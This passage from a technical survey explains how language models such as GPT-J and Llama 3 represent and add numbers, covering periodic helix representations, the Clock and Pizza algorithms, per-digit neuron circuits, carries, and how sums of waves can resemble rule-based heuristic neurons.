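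P(i, j) is the probability that the two words occur together, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. Now suppose that for the twelve months this entry depends only on how many months lie between i and j. Each row of the table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The patterns that make up any such table are sines and cosines, so the embedding of each month consists of waves over the calendar, and the strongest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle. If the entries fall off exponentially with distance, the wave that completes n cycles per year has an amplitude proportional to

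√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly they fall off. Slow waves are therefore stronger than fast ones. For sequences that don't wrap around, such as years, the theory predicts an open curve with ripples.

Karkada and colleagues confirmed these shapes in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The circle of months survived even when they erased all information about which months occur together, because the links between individual months and seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" are enough to restore the order. This fits the finding that the words around a number have a large effect on the transformer.

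They tested months, years and US states, but not integers themselves. Their exponential case could explain the line and the slow wave of period 100 in the helix, but not the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, because it predicts steadily declining amplitudes. The more general version of the theory would predict spikes if numbers ten apart occurred together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. That seems plausible for text full of round numbers, but it hasn't been measured.

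Fu and colleagues found more direct evidence that the short periods come from decimal notation. They trained transformers from scratch on six-digit additions written in different bases. In base 10, probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 perfectly, and in base 15 they could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the probes did no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a remainder modulo 10 splits into separate remainders modulo 2 and 5, and one modulo 15 into remainders modulo 3 and 5, while one modulo 16 can't be split this way. This doesn't fully explain the failure in base 16, because the last digit still determines whether a number is even.

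The tokenizer also affects how a model represents numbers. When numbers span several tokens, the model has to compute each token of the answer modulo 1,000, because anything above 999 carries into the next token. Transformers trained on nine-digit additions split this way developed both spikes and readable remainders. Transformers trained on sums that fit in a single token did not reliably develop both, which is consistent with the absence of spikes in the GPT-2-XL that learned addition from scratch.

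The probes also bear on the modulo type in Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue, which includes moduli from 2 to 15. In the embeddings of Llama-3-8B, the model whose neurons they classified, κ is at least 99.8% for remainders modulo 2, 3, 5 and 10. It is 82% for 4 and about 10% for 9, and for 7 the probe does no better than chance. In the much larger DeepSeek-V3, κ is 84% for 7 and 92% for 9. A Llama neuron that responds to operands by their remainder modulo 7 therefore can't rely on a general pattern that a linear probe would find in the embeddings. Earlier layers might compute the remainder first. Training might also have fitted the neuron to individual numbers, since vectors with thousands of entries make it possible to separate almost any subset of 1,000 numbers from the rest.

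## Arithmetic neurons described as sums of waves

If a model stores numbers as positions on circles, it can add two numbers by adding their angles. On a circle of period 10, each step is 36°, so a number ending in 6 lies at 216° and one ending in 9 at 324°. For 36 + 59, these angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that GPT-J adds this way on all the circles of its helix. They call the method the Clock algorithm, after a mechanism others had found in much smaller networks.

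### The Clock in a small network

A network's internal state contains the cosines and sines of angles, not the angles themselves, so the network can't simply add two angles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied how a small network solves this problem. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 at 113. After training on 30% of all pairs, it could add nearly all the others.

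This network represents each number by cosines and sines at five main frequencies. If w is the angle of one step on a circle, two standard identities give the position of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb)

For 6 and 9 on the circle of period 10, the first line gives −1 and the second gives 0, the coordinates of 180°.

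The network then scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, the wave completes 14 cycles over the 113 numbers, or one about every 8.07 numbers, so a candidate that is 8 too high scores 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1. But the same candidate scores −0.99 at frequency 35. Only the correct answer gets the top score at all five frequencies.

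Nanda and colleagues tested this by removing waves from the logits. Removing any of the five main frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. They also described individual neurons with a formula containing products of cosines and sines at one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the formula explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values did not change the network's accuracy.

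### The same steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J has four steps:

1. The internal state at each operand's token contains that operand's helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into the helix of the sum, with some help from attention heads.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads turn the helix of the sum into logits.

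The main evidence comes from activation patching at the last token. At some layers, replacing the state there with the nearest helix for a + b, which has nine terms, restored more of the correct answer's logit than the state's first 27 principal components did.

To find out which components perform each step, they split each component's effect into direct and indirect parts. Ordinary activation patching gives the total effect. A variant called path patching gives the direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to the logits. The rest is the indirect effect, which depends on later components that use the component's output.

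Patching 11 of the 28 MLPs (14 to 27, except 15, 24 and 25) had 95% of the effect of patching all of them. Up to MLP 18, most of the effect is indirect, and the helix of the sum describes each successive MLP's output better. From MLP 19 on, the helix describes the outputs less well and more of the effect is direct. One would expect this pattern if the earlier MLPs build the helix and the later ones convert it into scores for particular tokens.

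### Three roles for attention heads

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and 20 of them account for 84% of the effect of patching them all. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave each of the 20 two scores:

operand score = indirect share of effect × (effect with operand helices only / effect with all three helices)

sum score = direct share of effect × (effect with sum helix only / effect with all three helices)

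The three helices are those of a, b and a + b. A head that only copies operands for later layers should have a high operand score, and a head that only passes the sum to the logits should have a high sum score. The researchers classified each head by its higher score, or as mixed if both scores were low.

| Role | Heads | Layers | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9 to 14, and two in 16 and 18 | Copy the helices of a and b to the last token, mostly for later MLPs |
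| Sum heads | 5 | 24 to 26, and one in 19 | Pass the helix of the sum from earlier MLPs to the logits |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15 to 18 | Supply later MLPs with all three helices |

The researchers wanted as few mixed heads as possible. With four mixed heads, a model that limited each of the others to its assigned helices kept almost 80% of the 20 heads' effect. With no mixed heads, it kept 70%. The three roles therefore describe the heads well, but the number of heads in each role depends on how much accuracy the researchers were willing to give up for a simpler description.

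Only the mixed heads could help create the helix of the sum, because the others either copy operands or receive a finished sum. Most of the addition must therefore happen in the MLPs.

### An equation for the pre-activation

GPT-J has 458,752 neurons, too many to patch one by one. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead estimated each neuron's effect from the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the neuron would change the output. They kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, and replaced all the others with their average activations. GPT-J still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. The patching experiments used only prompts that the intact model answers correctly, so the baseline for this figure is 100%, not the model's ordinary accuracy of 80.5%.

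The heat maps of these neurons' pre-activations have repeating patterns in a, b and a + b. The most common periods in a + b are 2, 5, 10 and 100, the same four that the researchers had used for the helix. They therefore modeled the pre-activation of every neuron with one equation:

N(a, b) = Σ [ cₜ × t + Σ c_T,t × cos(2π(t − d_T,t) / T) ]

The outer sum runs over t = a, b and a + b, and the inner sum runs over T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. This gives three linear terms and twelve cosines. Each c sets the strength of a term, and each d sets where a cosine peaks. For example, a neuron whose only term is cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) has its highest pre-activation, 1, when a + b ends in 5. The pre-activation is 0.81 when a + b ends in 4 or 6, and −1 when it ends in 0.

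The equation describes each neuron's heat map of 10,000 values with 27 adjustable numbers. A few of these numbers are redundant. For instance, the linear term in a + b adds nothing to the linear terms in a and b. The cosines in a + b are not redundant, because of the parallelogram constraint that Ameisen and colleagues described. If a neuron's pre-activation contains strong cosines in a + b, earlier layers must already have combined the operands.

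As expected, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the fitted pre-activations consist mostly of waves in a and b in MLPs 14 to 18, and mostly of waves in a + b from MLP 19 on. This supports the account well, because the MLPs' outputs also show this transition at layer 19.

The researchers tested how much the equation captures by replacing the real pre-activations of the top neurons with the fitted ones, again averaging out all other neurons. The model performed about 75% as well as it did with the real values, so it would complete roughly 60% of the prompts instead of 80%. Neurons with larger effects generally fit the equation better.

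They compared the fit only with the real pre-activations. Another formula with 27 adjustable numbers, perhaps one made of ranges and last digits, might have done as well. The 75% figure shows that waves preserve much of these neurons' function, but it doesn't show that waves describe the neurons better than types do.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation describes only what reaches a neuron. Its contribution to the answer also depends on the nonlinearity and the value vector.

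The nonlinearity matters most in MLPs 14 to 18. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is cos(wa) + cos(wb). This sum lacks the product of the two cosines that the Clock requires. If the nonlinearity squared its input, the result would include 2 × cos(wa) × cos(wb). Real nonlinearities have other shapes, but any curved function can create products in a similar way. These neurons therefore combine the operands largely through the nonlinearity, which the equation doesn't cover.

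Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge they could not isolate this step. They suspect that GPT-J uses the same identities as the small network, but their experiments show only that the operands' helices are the input and the sum's helix is the output.

To study the neurons' outputs, they applied the logit lens to the contributions of the 693 neurons responsible for most of the direct effect. A neuron that responds mainly to one period in a + b often raises and lowers logits with the same period. However, simple cosines did not describe these logits well. A period of 200 was also common, possibly because it separates the numbers below 100 from those between 100 and 198.

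In the model's final logits, the strongest wave most often has period 10, so numbers 10 above or below the correct sum also get high scores. This fits GPT-J's tendency to miss by 10. Many of its wrong numbers are 10 too low, and 28% are 10 too high. The logits also tend to fall as the candidate numbers get larger, which would explain why low answers are more common.

The account is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. Its operand helices work about as expected, but patching in the helix of the sum restores less of the answer than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think gated MLPs may allow other methods of addition. A gated neuron multiplies two terms, so it could produce a product like cos(wa) × cos(wb) without relying on the bend in its nonlinearity. They also note that the Llama neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study have activation patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J, and they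 accept that a model may use the Clock together with other methods. The weaker results for Llama matter when comparing this account with the heuristic types, because most of the published neurons with assigned types come from Llama 3.

### Adding by averaging

Other small networks suggest how MLPs might combine two circles without multiplying. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. In one version, they fixed the attention to always weight both operands equally. Ordinary attention can multiply because it scales the information it copies by weights that depend on the tokens, but this fixed attention can only average.

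Averaging is enough to find the sum. On the circle of period 10, the midpoint between 6 and 9 lies in the direction of 270°, halfway between 216° and 324°. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies in the same direction but farther from the center, and the midpoint between 1 and 4 lies on the opposite side, at 90°. All pairs whose sum ends in 5 have midpoints on one line through the center, and each of the other last digits has its own line. The network only has to determine which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions around the lines look like slices, so this method is called the Pizza.

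To get the angle of the sum, the network has to double the angle of the midpoint. Doubling 270° gives 540°, or 180° after a full turn, and doubling 90° also gives 180°. Both ends of the line therefore lead to 5. The resulting logit for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance depends on how far apart the operands are. It is 0.59 for 6 and 9, 0.95 for 7 and 8, and zero for 0 and 5. The midpoint of 1 and 6 is also at the center, so this circle alone can't distinguish 0 + 5 from 1 + 6.

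A network can cover such gaps with other circles on which the same operands are not opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles. With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. A second network with ordinary attention showed no such dependence on a − b, and the researchers concluded it used the Clock.

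### How many neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP doubles the angle, but they did so by checking every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the neurons do it. The networks in that paper use ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which shifts its wave along the circle. Its pre-activation is proportional to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ), where w(a + b)/2 is half the angle of the sum, and its contribution to the logit of c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is therefore twice the input phase, which holds almost exactly in the trained neurons (R² above 0.99).

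When the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ × cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is the Clock's score times a constant. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. Too few rectangles give wrong answers. For example, with only four evenly spaced phases on the circle of period 10, 5 would score higher than 3 for a sum that ends in 3.

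In the main network, which has 512 neurons and four main frequencies, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error using only the weights, without running every input, but this limit was much looser, at 48% to 70%. Of the 151 retrained networks they then examined, 100 had the same main frequency on the input and output sides of every neuron. In those 100, the measured errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

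If MLPs in a language model worked this way, a neuron's most important property would be its phase, which can take any value. Two neurons with similar phases would do nearly the same job, and no single neuron would compute the answer or even one digit of it. Nobody has shown that GPT-J's MLPs integrate like this, although Kantamneni and Tegmark mention the result as an example of the many ways to implement the missing step.

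### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different methods

Yip and colleagues noticed that their Pizza networks' logits looked more like a Clock's. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the main network's logits, and the Pizza formula explained 86%. This is because most neurons also have a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the correct answer's logit when the operands are nearly opposite each other, where the Pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, which would remove these weaker waves and probably explains why the Pizza formula fit so well in their test.

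Two later papers argue that the networks share a method. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. In all of them, the pre-activations of first-layer neurons were close to a cosine in a plus a cosine in b. In later layers of transformers, the best description also needed cosines in a + b. The same kinds of waves appear in the same order in the equation for GPT-J.

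The researchers compare the method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from several remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13 is 10. A neuron could help with this kind of calculation by responding only to numbers with one particular remainder. Most of the trained neurons are less exact and respond to numbers that are close together on the circle for their frequency, more strongly to those near the middle of the group. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset, because a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder.

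Exact remainders are possible only if the frequency and the modulus have a common factor. With modulus 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide 66, but they usually learned others too. The researchers found no meaningful difference between neurons with frequencies that divide 66 and neurons with other frequencies. In these networks, at least, a neuron that responds to an exact remainder is just a wave neuron whose period is a whole number.

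Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and questioned whether the small networks ever use the Clock as originally described. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each group's pre-activations, which would form a circle if attention had already added the angles but fill a disc if it had only averaged the two points.

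Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the disc in networks with both ordinary and fixed attention. It also appeared in the network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of the Clock, where two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. The similarity held across hundreds of newly trained networks. Networks that received the two operands as separate inputs formed a torus, a surface with one position for every pair of points on two circles. The disc is a flattened version of this torus. They conclude that the circle can occur in theory but does not arise at this stage in practice.

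All of this work concerns networks trained only on modular addition. If it carries over to GPT-J, MLPs 14 to 18 may begin with something like an average of the operands' helices and create the sum's helix through their nonlinearities. The name "Clock" would then describe the input and output but not the steps between them. One way to investigate this is to measure whether the sum's helix weakens when the operands lie opposite each other on one of the circles.

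Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime number seemed to need waves of every frequency, which suggested a more complicated method than for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this impression to the order in which researchers had arranged the numbers. If the numbers are instead ordered as successive powers of a suitable number, multiplication becomes addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Multiplying 2, the second power, by 6, the third, gives the fifth power, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With this ordering, the network's representation consists of a few waves, as it does for addition, and its neurons fall into clear groups by frequency. Ordinary multiplication doesn't wrap around a prime, so this doesn't explain the multiplication neurons of language models, but it shows that a neuron without a visible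 pattern on one heat map may have a simple one when the axes are in a different order.

### Two studies of GPT-J with different prompts

GPT-J does far better at addition in Kantamneni and Tegmark's study than in Nikankin and colleagues', but the tasks were quite different:

| | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Nikankin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Operands | 0 to 99 | 0 to 300 |
| Prompt for GPT-J | "Output ONLY a number." followed by the sum | The sum alone |
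| GPT-J accuracy | 80.5% | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B accuracy | 77.2% | 30% |
| Llama accuracy | 98.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 97% (Llama-3-8B) |

Kantamneni and Tegmark first tried prompting with the sum alone and got significantly worse results, so the instruction explains part of the gap. The larger operands probably explain much of the rest. All three models make more mistakes as the operands grow, and pairs of numbers below 100 are only 11% of the pairs up to 300. Because the two studies differ in both the instruction and the operand range, their figures don't show how much each one matters. Llama's accuracy hardly differs between the two studies.

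The pattern a neuron appears to follow also depends on the range of operands. GPT-J's representation of numbers has a break at 100, so a wave that fits a neuron's pre-activation up to 99 might not continue past 99. In addition, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted pre-activations, which Nikankin and colleagues' matching program doesn't use. A neuron could therefore fit the wave equation in one study and the label "result from 150 to 180" in the other without contradiction.

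## Grouping neurons by the digit they help to compute

The heuristic types describe a neuron by the rule it follows, and the wave equation describes it by its periods. A third approach groups neurons by which digit of the result they help to compute. A neuron for even results follows a modulo rule and a neuron for results ending in 6 follows a pattern rule, but both would belong to the units-digit group.

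Errors in addition suggest that the model works with individual digits. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers and found that most wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. A model that represented numbers only by their size would tend to be off by small amounts.

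### Reading each digit from a circle

Levy and Geva trained a circular probe for each digit of a number. The probe is a matrix P with two rows that turns the internal state h at the number's last token into a point on a circle:

P × h ≈ [cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)]

Here t is the digit and b is the base. The researchers trained the probes on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000, tested them on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if the probes got every digit right.

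In base 10, Levy and Geva recovered 91% of the numbers from Llama 3 8B and 92% from Mistral 7B, an open model that splits numbers into single digits. In base 5 they recovered 67% and 72%, and no other base gave more than 16%. Using a single circle for the whole number almost never recovered it.

The comparison is unfair to small bases because they need more digits. A number near 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2, so probes that got each digit right 85% of the time would recover only about 17% of such numbers. The low score for base 2 therefore doesn't mean parity is hard to read. But bases 13 and 14 need only three digits and still scored about 6%, so base 10 does stand out.

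The probes can't show whether the model stores digits or periodic functions of the whole number. On a circle of period 100, the numbers from 60 to 69 span 32.4°, which is less than the 36° between neighboring digits on a probe's circle. A probe that rounds to the nearest digit could therefore read the tens digit correctly from the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe.

To test whether Llama uses these circles, Levy and Geva edited its layer 3 state on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". They reversed the part of the state that lies along a probe's two directions. This moves the point to the opposite side of the circle and should change the digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 15% of cases for the hundreds and units digits and 10% for the tens digit. About half of the answers were close, for example with the changed digit off by 1. A similar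 change along a straight line produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time.

The circles evidently influence the answer, but the success rate is low for such a strong intervention. The researchers multiplied the reversed part by 19, roughly the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They suspect the model has other representations of the number or copies some information before layer 3. The prompts also required the model only to repeat a number, so the experiment doesn't show that the model adds digit by digit.

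### Selecting neurons with the Fisher score

In *Modular Arithmetic*, a group at the German Research Center for AI looked for separate sets of neurons that compute the units, tens and hundreds digits. They used 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions with three-digit operands and results, each preceded by one solved example. None of the problems involved a carry, so each digit of the result depended on just two operand digits.

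For each neuron and digit position, the researchers sorted the prompts into classes by the pair of operand digits at that position. The sums 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong to the same class for the units position because all three contain 7 + 1. The Fisher score compares the differences between classes with the spread inside them:

F = Σ n_c (μ_c − μ)² / Σ n_c σ_c²

Both sums run over the classes c. Class c has n_c prompts, on which the neuron's activation has mean μ_c and variance σ_c². The mean over all prompts is μ. The digit pair accounts for F / (1 + F) of the neuron's total variation, so a score of 0.6 corresponds to 38%.

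Neurons with scores above a threshold formed the circuit for each digit position. The researchers tried seven thresholds and reported the one that worked best for each circuit. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the best thresholds were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds.

On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to at least one circuit, roughly forty times as many as the 200 per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed. So many neurons can qualify because the Fisher score measures how much a neuron varies with a digit, whether or not the neuron affects the answer. Only the operands differ between prompts, so almost everything that varies in the network varies with some digit.

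The paper's comparison of addition with subtraction suggests that circuits are smaller in some layers. In layer 16, the two operations share four of their 50 highest-ranked tens neurons, and still only four of their 1,000 highest-ranked. Two random sets of 1,000 would share about 70, so at least one of the lists was probably much shorter than 1,000.

### Replacing one digit of the answer

The researchers tested the circuits by copying activations from a source prompt into a base prompt. For example, the base could be 123 + 456 = 579 and the source 123 + 562 = 685. If the circuits are separate, copying the activations of the units neurons should change the base answer to 575, copying those of the tens neurons should change it to 589, and copying those of the hundreds neurons should change it to 679. In Llama 3 8B, they copied activations from layer 15 or 16 to layer 24. They also tested Llama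 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, another open model with multi-digit number tokens.

The table gives the share of 200 pairs in which the model's answer changed to exactly the intended number. The two problems in each pair had the same first operand, and their second operands differed in every digit.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
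| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These results are good for an intervention that has to change one digit and preserve two others. For the hundreds digit in Llama 3 8B additions, the intended answer's average probability rose from 0.23% to 45.79%. The tens digit was the hardest to change in both Llama models.

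The separation is less clean than the low probabilities of other digit combinations suggest. When the researchers replaced the units neurons in Llama 3 8B additions, the original answer lost 79 percentage points of probability. The intended answer gained 31, other combinations of base and source digits gained 18, and answers outside these combinations gained the remaining 30. Any three-digit answer in that last group has at least one digit that matches neither the base result nor the source result at that position, so copying the circuit often changes a digit without setting it to the source's value.

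### Carries

Separate digit circuits are enough for 347 + 231, but in 347 + 415 the units add up to 12, so the tens digit has to increase by 1. To see whether the units circuit passes on this carry, the researchers copied its activations from 347 + 415 = 762 into 347 + 231 = 578. The answer should become 582 if the circuit passes on the carry and 572 if it doesn't. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more than that of the answer with it. They found the same between tens and hundreds, so they think a separate mechanism probably handles carries.

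The neuron selection method makes this result more likely. A neuron that responds only to carries would have been nearly inactive on all the carry-free prompts, so selection by Fisher score could easily have missed it.

Other evidence shows that carry information is present in the same part of the network. Yan trained linear probes to detect a carry at each position in the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. The probes' accuracy began to rise around layer 14 and was close to 100% by layer 19. The tens and hundreds neurons might use this information directly. They might also use an estimate of the whole sum, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does to compensate for the carry that its last-digit path drops.

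### Models that write one digit at a time

Llama 3 has to compute all three digits at once because its answer is a single token. Gemma 2 9B writes 578 as "5", "7" and "8" in separate steps, so the first step needs only the hundreds digit and any carry from the tens. The Fisher scores reflect this. From layer 28 on, 70% to 90% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to the hundreds circuit. The tens circuit was large only in layers 28 to 31, and no neuron reached the threshold for the units circuit. Copying the hundreds circuit changed the first digit almost every time, but this is weak evidence because doing so replaced most of each layer.

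The short-lived tens circuit fits *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), an earlier paper by three members of the group, which proposed that models look only one digit ahead when they add. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so there is a carry into the hundreds only because 7 + 5 exceeds 9. A model that looks only one digit ahead doesn't take the units into account when it produces the hundreds digit, so it has to guess whether the answer to the second sum starts with 3 or 4.

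Linear probes support this for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. While these models were producing the first digit, the probes' accuracy for the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer. Both models also had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens digits added up to 9. In Llama 3 8B, the probes could read all three digits.

The numerical prediction is less convincing because it treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Baeumel and colleagues reasoned that only one of these sums requires a guess, so the first digit should be right 97.4% of the time. But ten of the 100 digit pairs add up to 9, the sum that requires a guess, so with evenly distributed digits the prediction should be 95%. Gemma reached 97.1% without a solved example and 98.0% with one, and Mistral reached 94.6% and 97.5%. Both of Gemma's results are above 95%, which suggests that it has at least some information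 about the units digits.

### Typed neurons as parts of digit circuits

The researchers propose that many heuristic neurons are single-neuron approximations of steps in the digit circuits. They examined the 20 neurons with the highest Fisher scores for each digit position in each of layers 15 to 24 of Llama 3 8B, 600 selections in all. For each neuron, they drew a ten-by-ten map of its average activation for every pair of operand digits at one position.

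Many of the maps matched familiar heuristics. In the units circuit, neuron 19/136 responds to even results, 21/2862 to results ending in 6, and 15/425 to second operands ending in 2. In the tens circuit, 17/232 responds to first operands with a 0 in the tens place. In the hundreds circuit, 23/2705 responds to results from 900 to 999.

The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and they don't count how many neurons fit. Their selection also favors the proposal, because the highest Fisher scores belong to the neurons that depend most cleanly on one digit position. Nikankin and colleagues chose neurons for their effect on the answer, so their catalogue is a better test. If typed neurons are parts of digit circuits, most of their rules should depend on a single digit. For numbers up to 999, the rules divide as follows:

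| Digits needed to check the rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| One | Ends in 8; has a 5 in the tens place; is even; is congruent to 4 modulo 5; lies between 900 and 999 |
| Two | Lies between 250 and 259; matches 0.5; is congruent to 0 modulo 4 |
| Three | Lies between 150 and 180; is congruent to 0 modulo 3, 7, 8 or 13 |

The numbers in a range of length 100 that starts at a multiple of 100 all share the same hundreds digit, but the range from 150 to 180 doesn't correspond to any single digit. Of the 83 modulo rules for each number, only the seven for moduli 2 and 5 depend on the units digit alone. The proposal therefore works well for last digits, parity and some wide ranges, but it doesn't explain the narrower ranges or most of the moduli.

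Even an ideal narrow-range neuron would be excluded by its Fisher scores. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 when the result is between 450 and 479 and 0 otherwise. In carry-free additions, 3 of the 36 possible hundreds pairs add up to 4, and 21 of the 55 tens pairs add up to 5, 6 or 7. If the digit pairs are evenly distributed, the neuron's Fisher score is 0.57 for hundreds, 0.06 for tens and 0 for units. All three are below the thresholds for Llama 3 8B, so the neuron would not belong to any digit circuit, although it would be useful for finding the answer.

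A digit map can also make a neuron look more like a digit detector than it is. The map shows averages over all the other digits, so a neuron that responds to results from 930 to 960 would appear on the hundreds map as a neuron for 9. Nikankin and colleagues' neuron for second operands from 105 to 205 would look much like a neuron for a hundreds digit of 1.

Sums with carries can distinguish these possibilities. Without a carry into the hundreds, the result lies between 900 and 999 exactly when the hundreds digits add up to 9. In 467 + 452 = 919, the hundreds digits add up to only 8, and the carry from the tens adds 1. Neuron 23/2705 should respond to this sum if it detects the range, but stay inactive if it only adds the two hundreds digits.

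## How a sum of waves comes to look like a type

A heat map may not show whether neuron 23/2705 responds to a digit or to a range, or whether a neuron follows a rule or a wave. The nonlinearity cuts off the low parts of a wave, and for some periods the remaining peaks match a rule such as "ends in 8".

McCracken and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that add modulo a fixed number. They show that if a neuron's pre-activation is a single wave, then after the nonlinearity the neuron is active on an approximate coset, most strongly at the coset's center. They acknowledge that the proof is short because they defined approximate cosets to fit what such neurons do. No published study seems to extend the argument to the heuristic types of language models. The calculations below do so, but they are derived from the wave equation and the published matching rule rather than measured in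 real neurons.

### From a wave to a rule

Let s be the result of the prompt, and suppose a neuron's pre-activation is one wave of period T that peaks at d. A simple nonlinearity subtracts a threshold θ and replaces negative values with zero:

activation = max(0, cos(2π(s − d)/T) − θ)

The table shows what remains for five periods.

| Period | Peak | Lowest value that fits the rule | Highest value that doesn't | Threshold | Results that activate the neuron |
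|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Even numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 2, 7, 12 and so on (2 modulo 5) |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | Numbers ending in 8 |
| 100 | 54.5 | 0.960 | 0.941 | 0.95 | 50 to 59, 150 to 159 and so on |
| 200 | 165 | 0.891 | 0.876 | 0.88 | 150 to 180, then 350 to 380 |

The rules are equally exact, but the gap between results that fit the rule and results that don't shrinks from 2 for parity to about 0.02 for the tens digit. A wave of period 2 has only two possible values, so it is already a category. The tens-digit boundaries at 50 and 59 depend entirely on the threshold. If the threshold were 0.94, the neuron would also respond to 49 and 60 and would not be called a tens-digit neuron.

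Adding waves together makes a rule sharper. If waves of periods 2, 5 and 10 all peak at 8, their sum is 3 for results ending in 8 and at most 0.5 for any other result. Any threshold between 0.5 and 3 then gives a final-digit neuron that activates only for results ending in 8. With the period-10 wave alone, the threshold would have to be between 0.81 and 1.

Slow terms produce ranges. In subtraction with operands up to 300, no result reaches 350, so the period-200 wave produces only one band, from 150 to 180. A linear term can also produce a range. A neuron whose activation falls linearly as the sum of the operands rises scores 0.65 on both "first operand from 0 to 100" and "second operand from 0 to 100". The addition neuron 16/10226 has both labels, but it also has "first operand from 0 to 50", which the linear term alone would not produce.

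All of this assumes that the wave dominates the pre-activation. Fu and colleagues showed with their LSTM that other variation in a representation can keep a linear readout from detecting even a strong period-10 wave.

### A wave with a perfect matching score

The matching program compares the prompts that fit a rule with an equally long list of the neuron's strongest prompts. An addition neuron might have an activation of exactly cos(2π(s − 8)/10), where s is the result, with no threshold, and a value vector that gives every number the same positive logit. With operands up to 300, the result ends in 8 for 9,060 additions. The activation is 1 on all of them and at most 0.81 on the others, so the two lists are identical and the neuron scores 1.0 for "result ends in 8". A perfect detector, with activation 1 on these prompts and 0 on the rest, gets the same score, even though the wave is still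 81% as strong on results ending in 7 or 9 as on those ending in 8.

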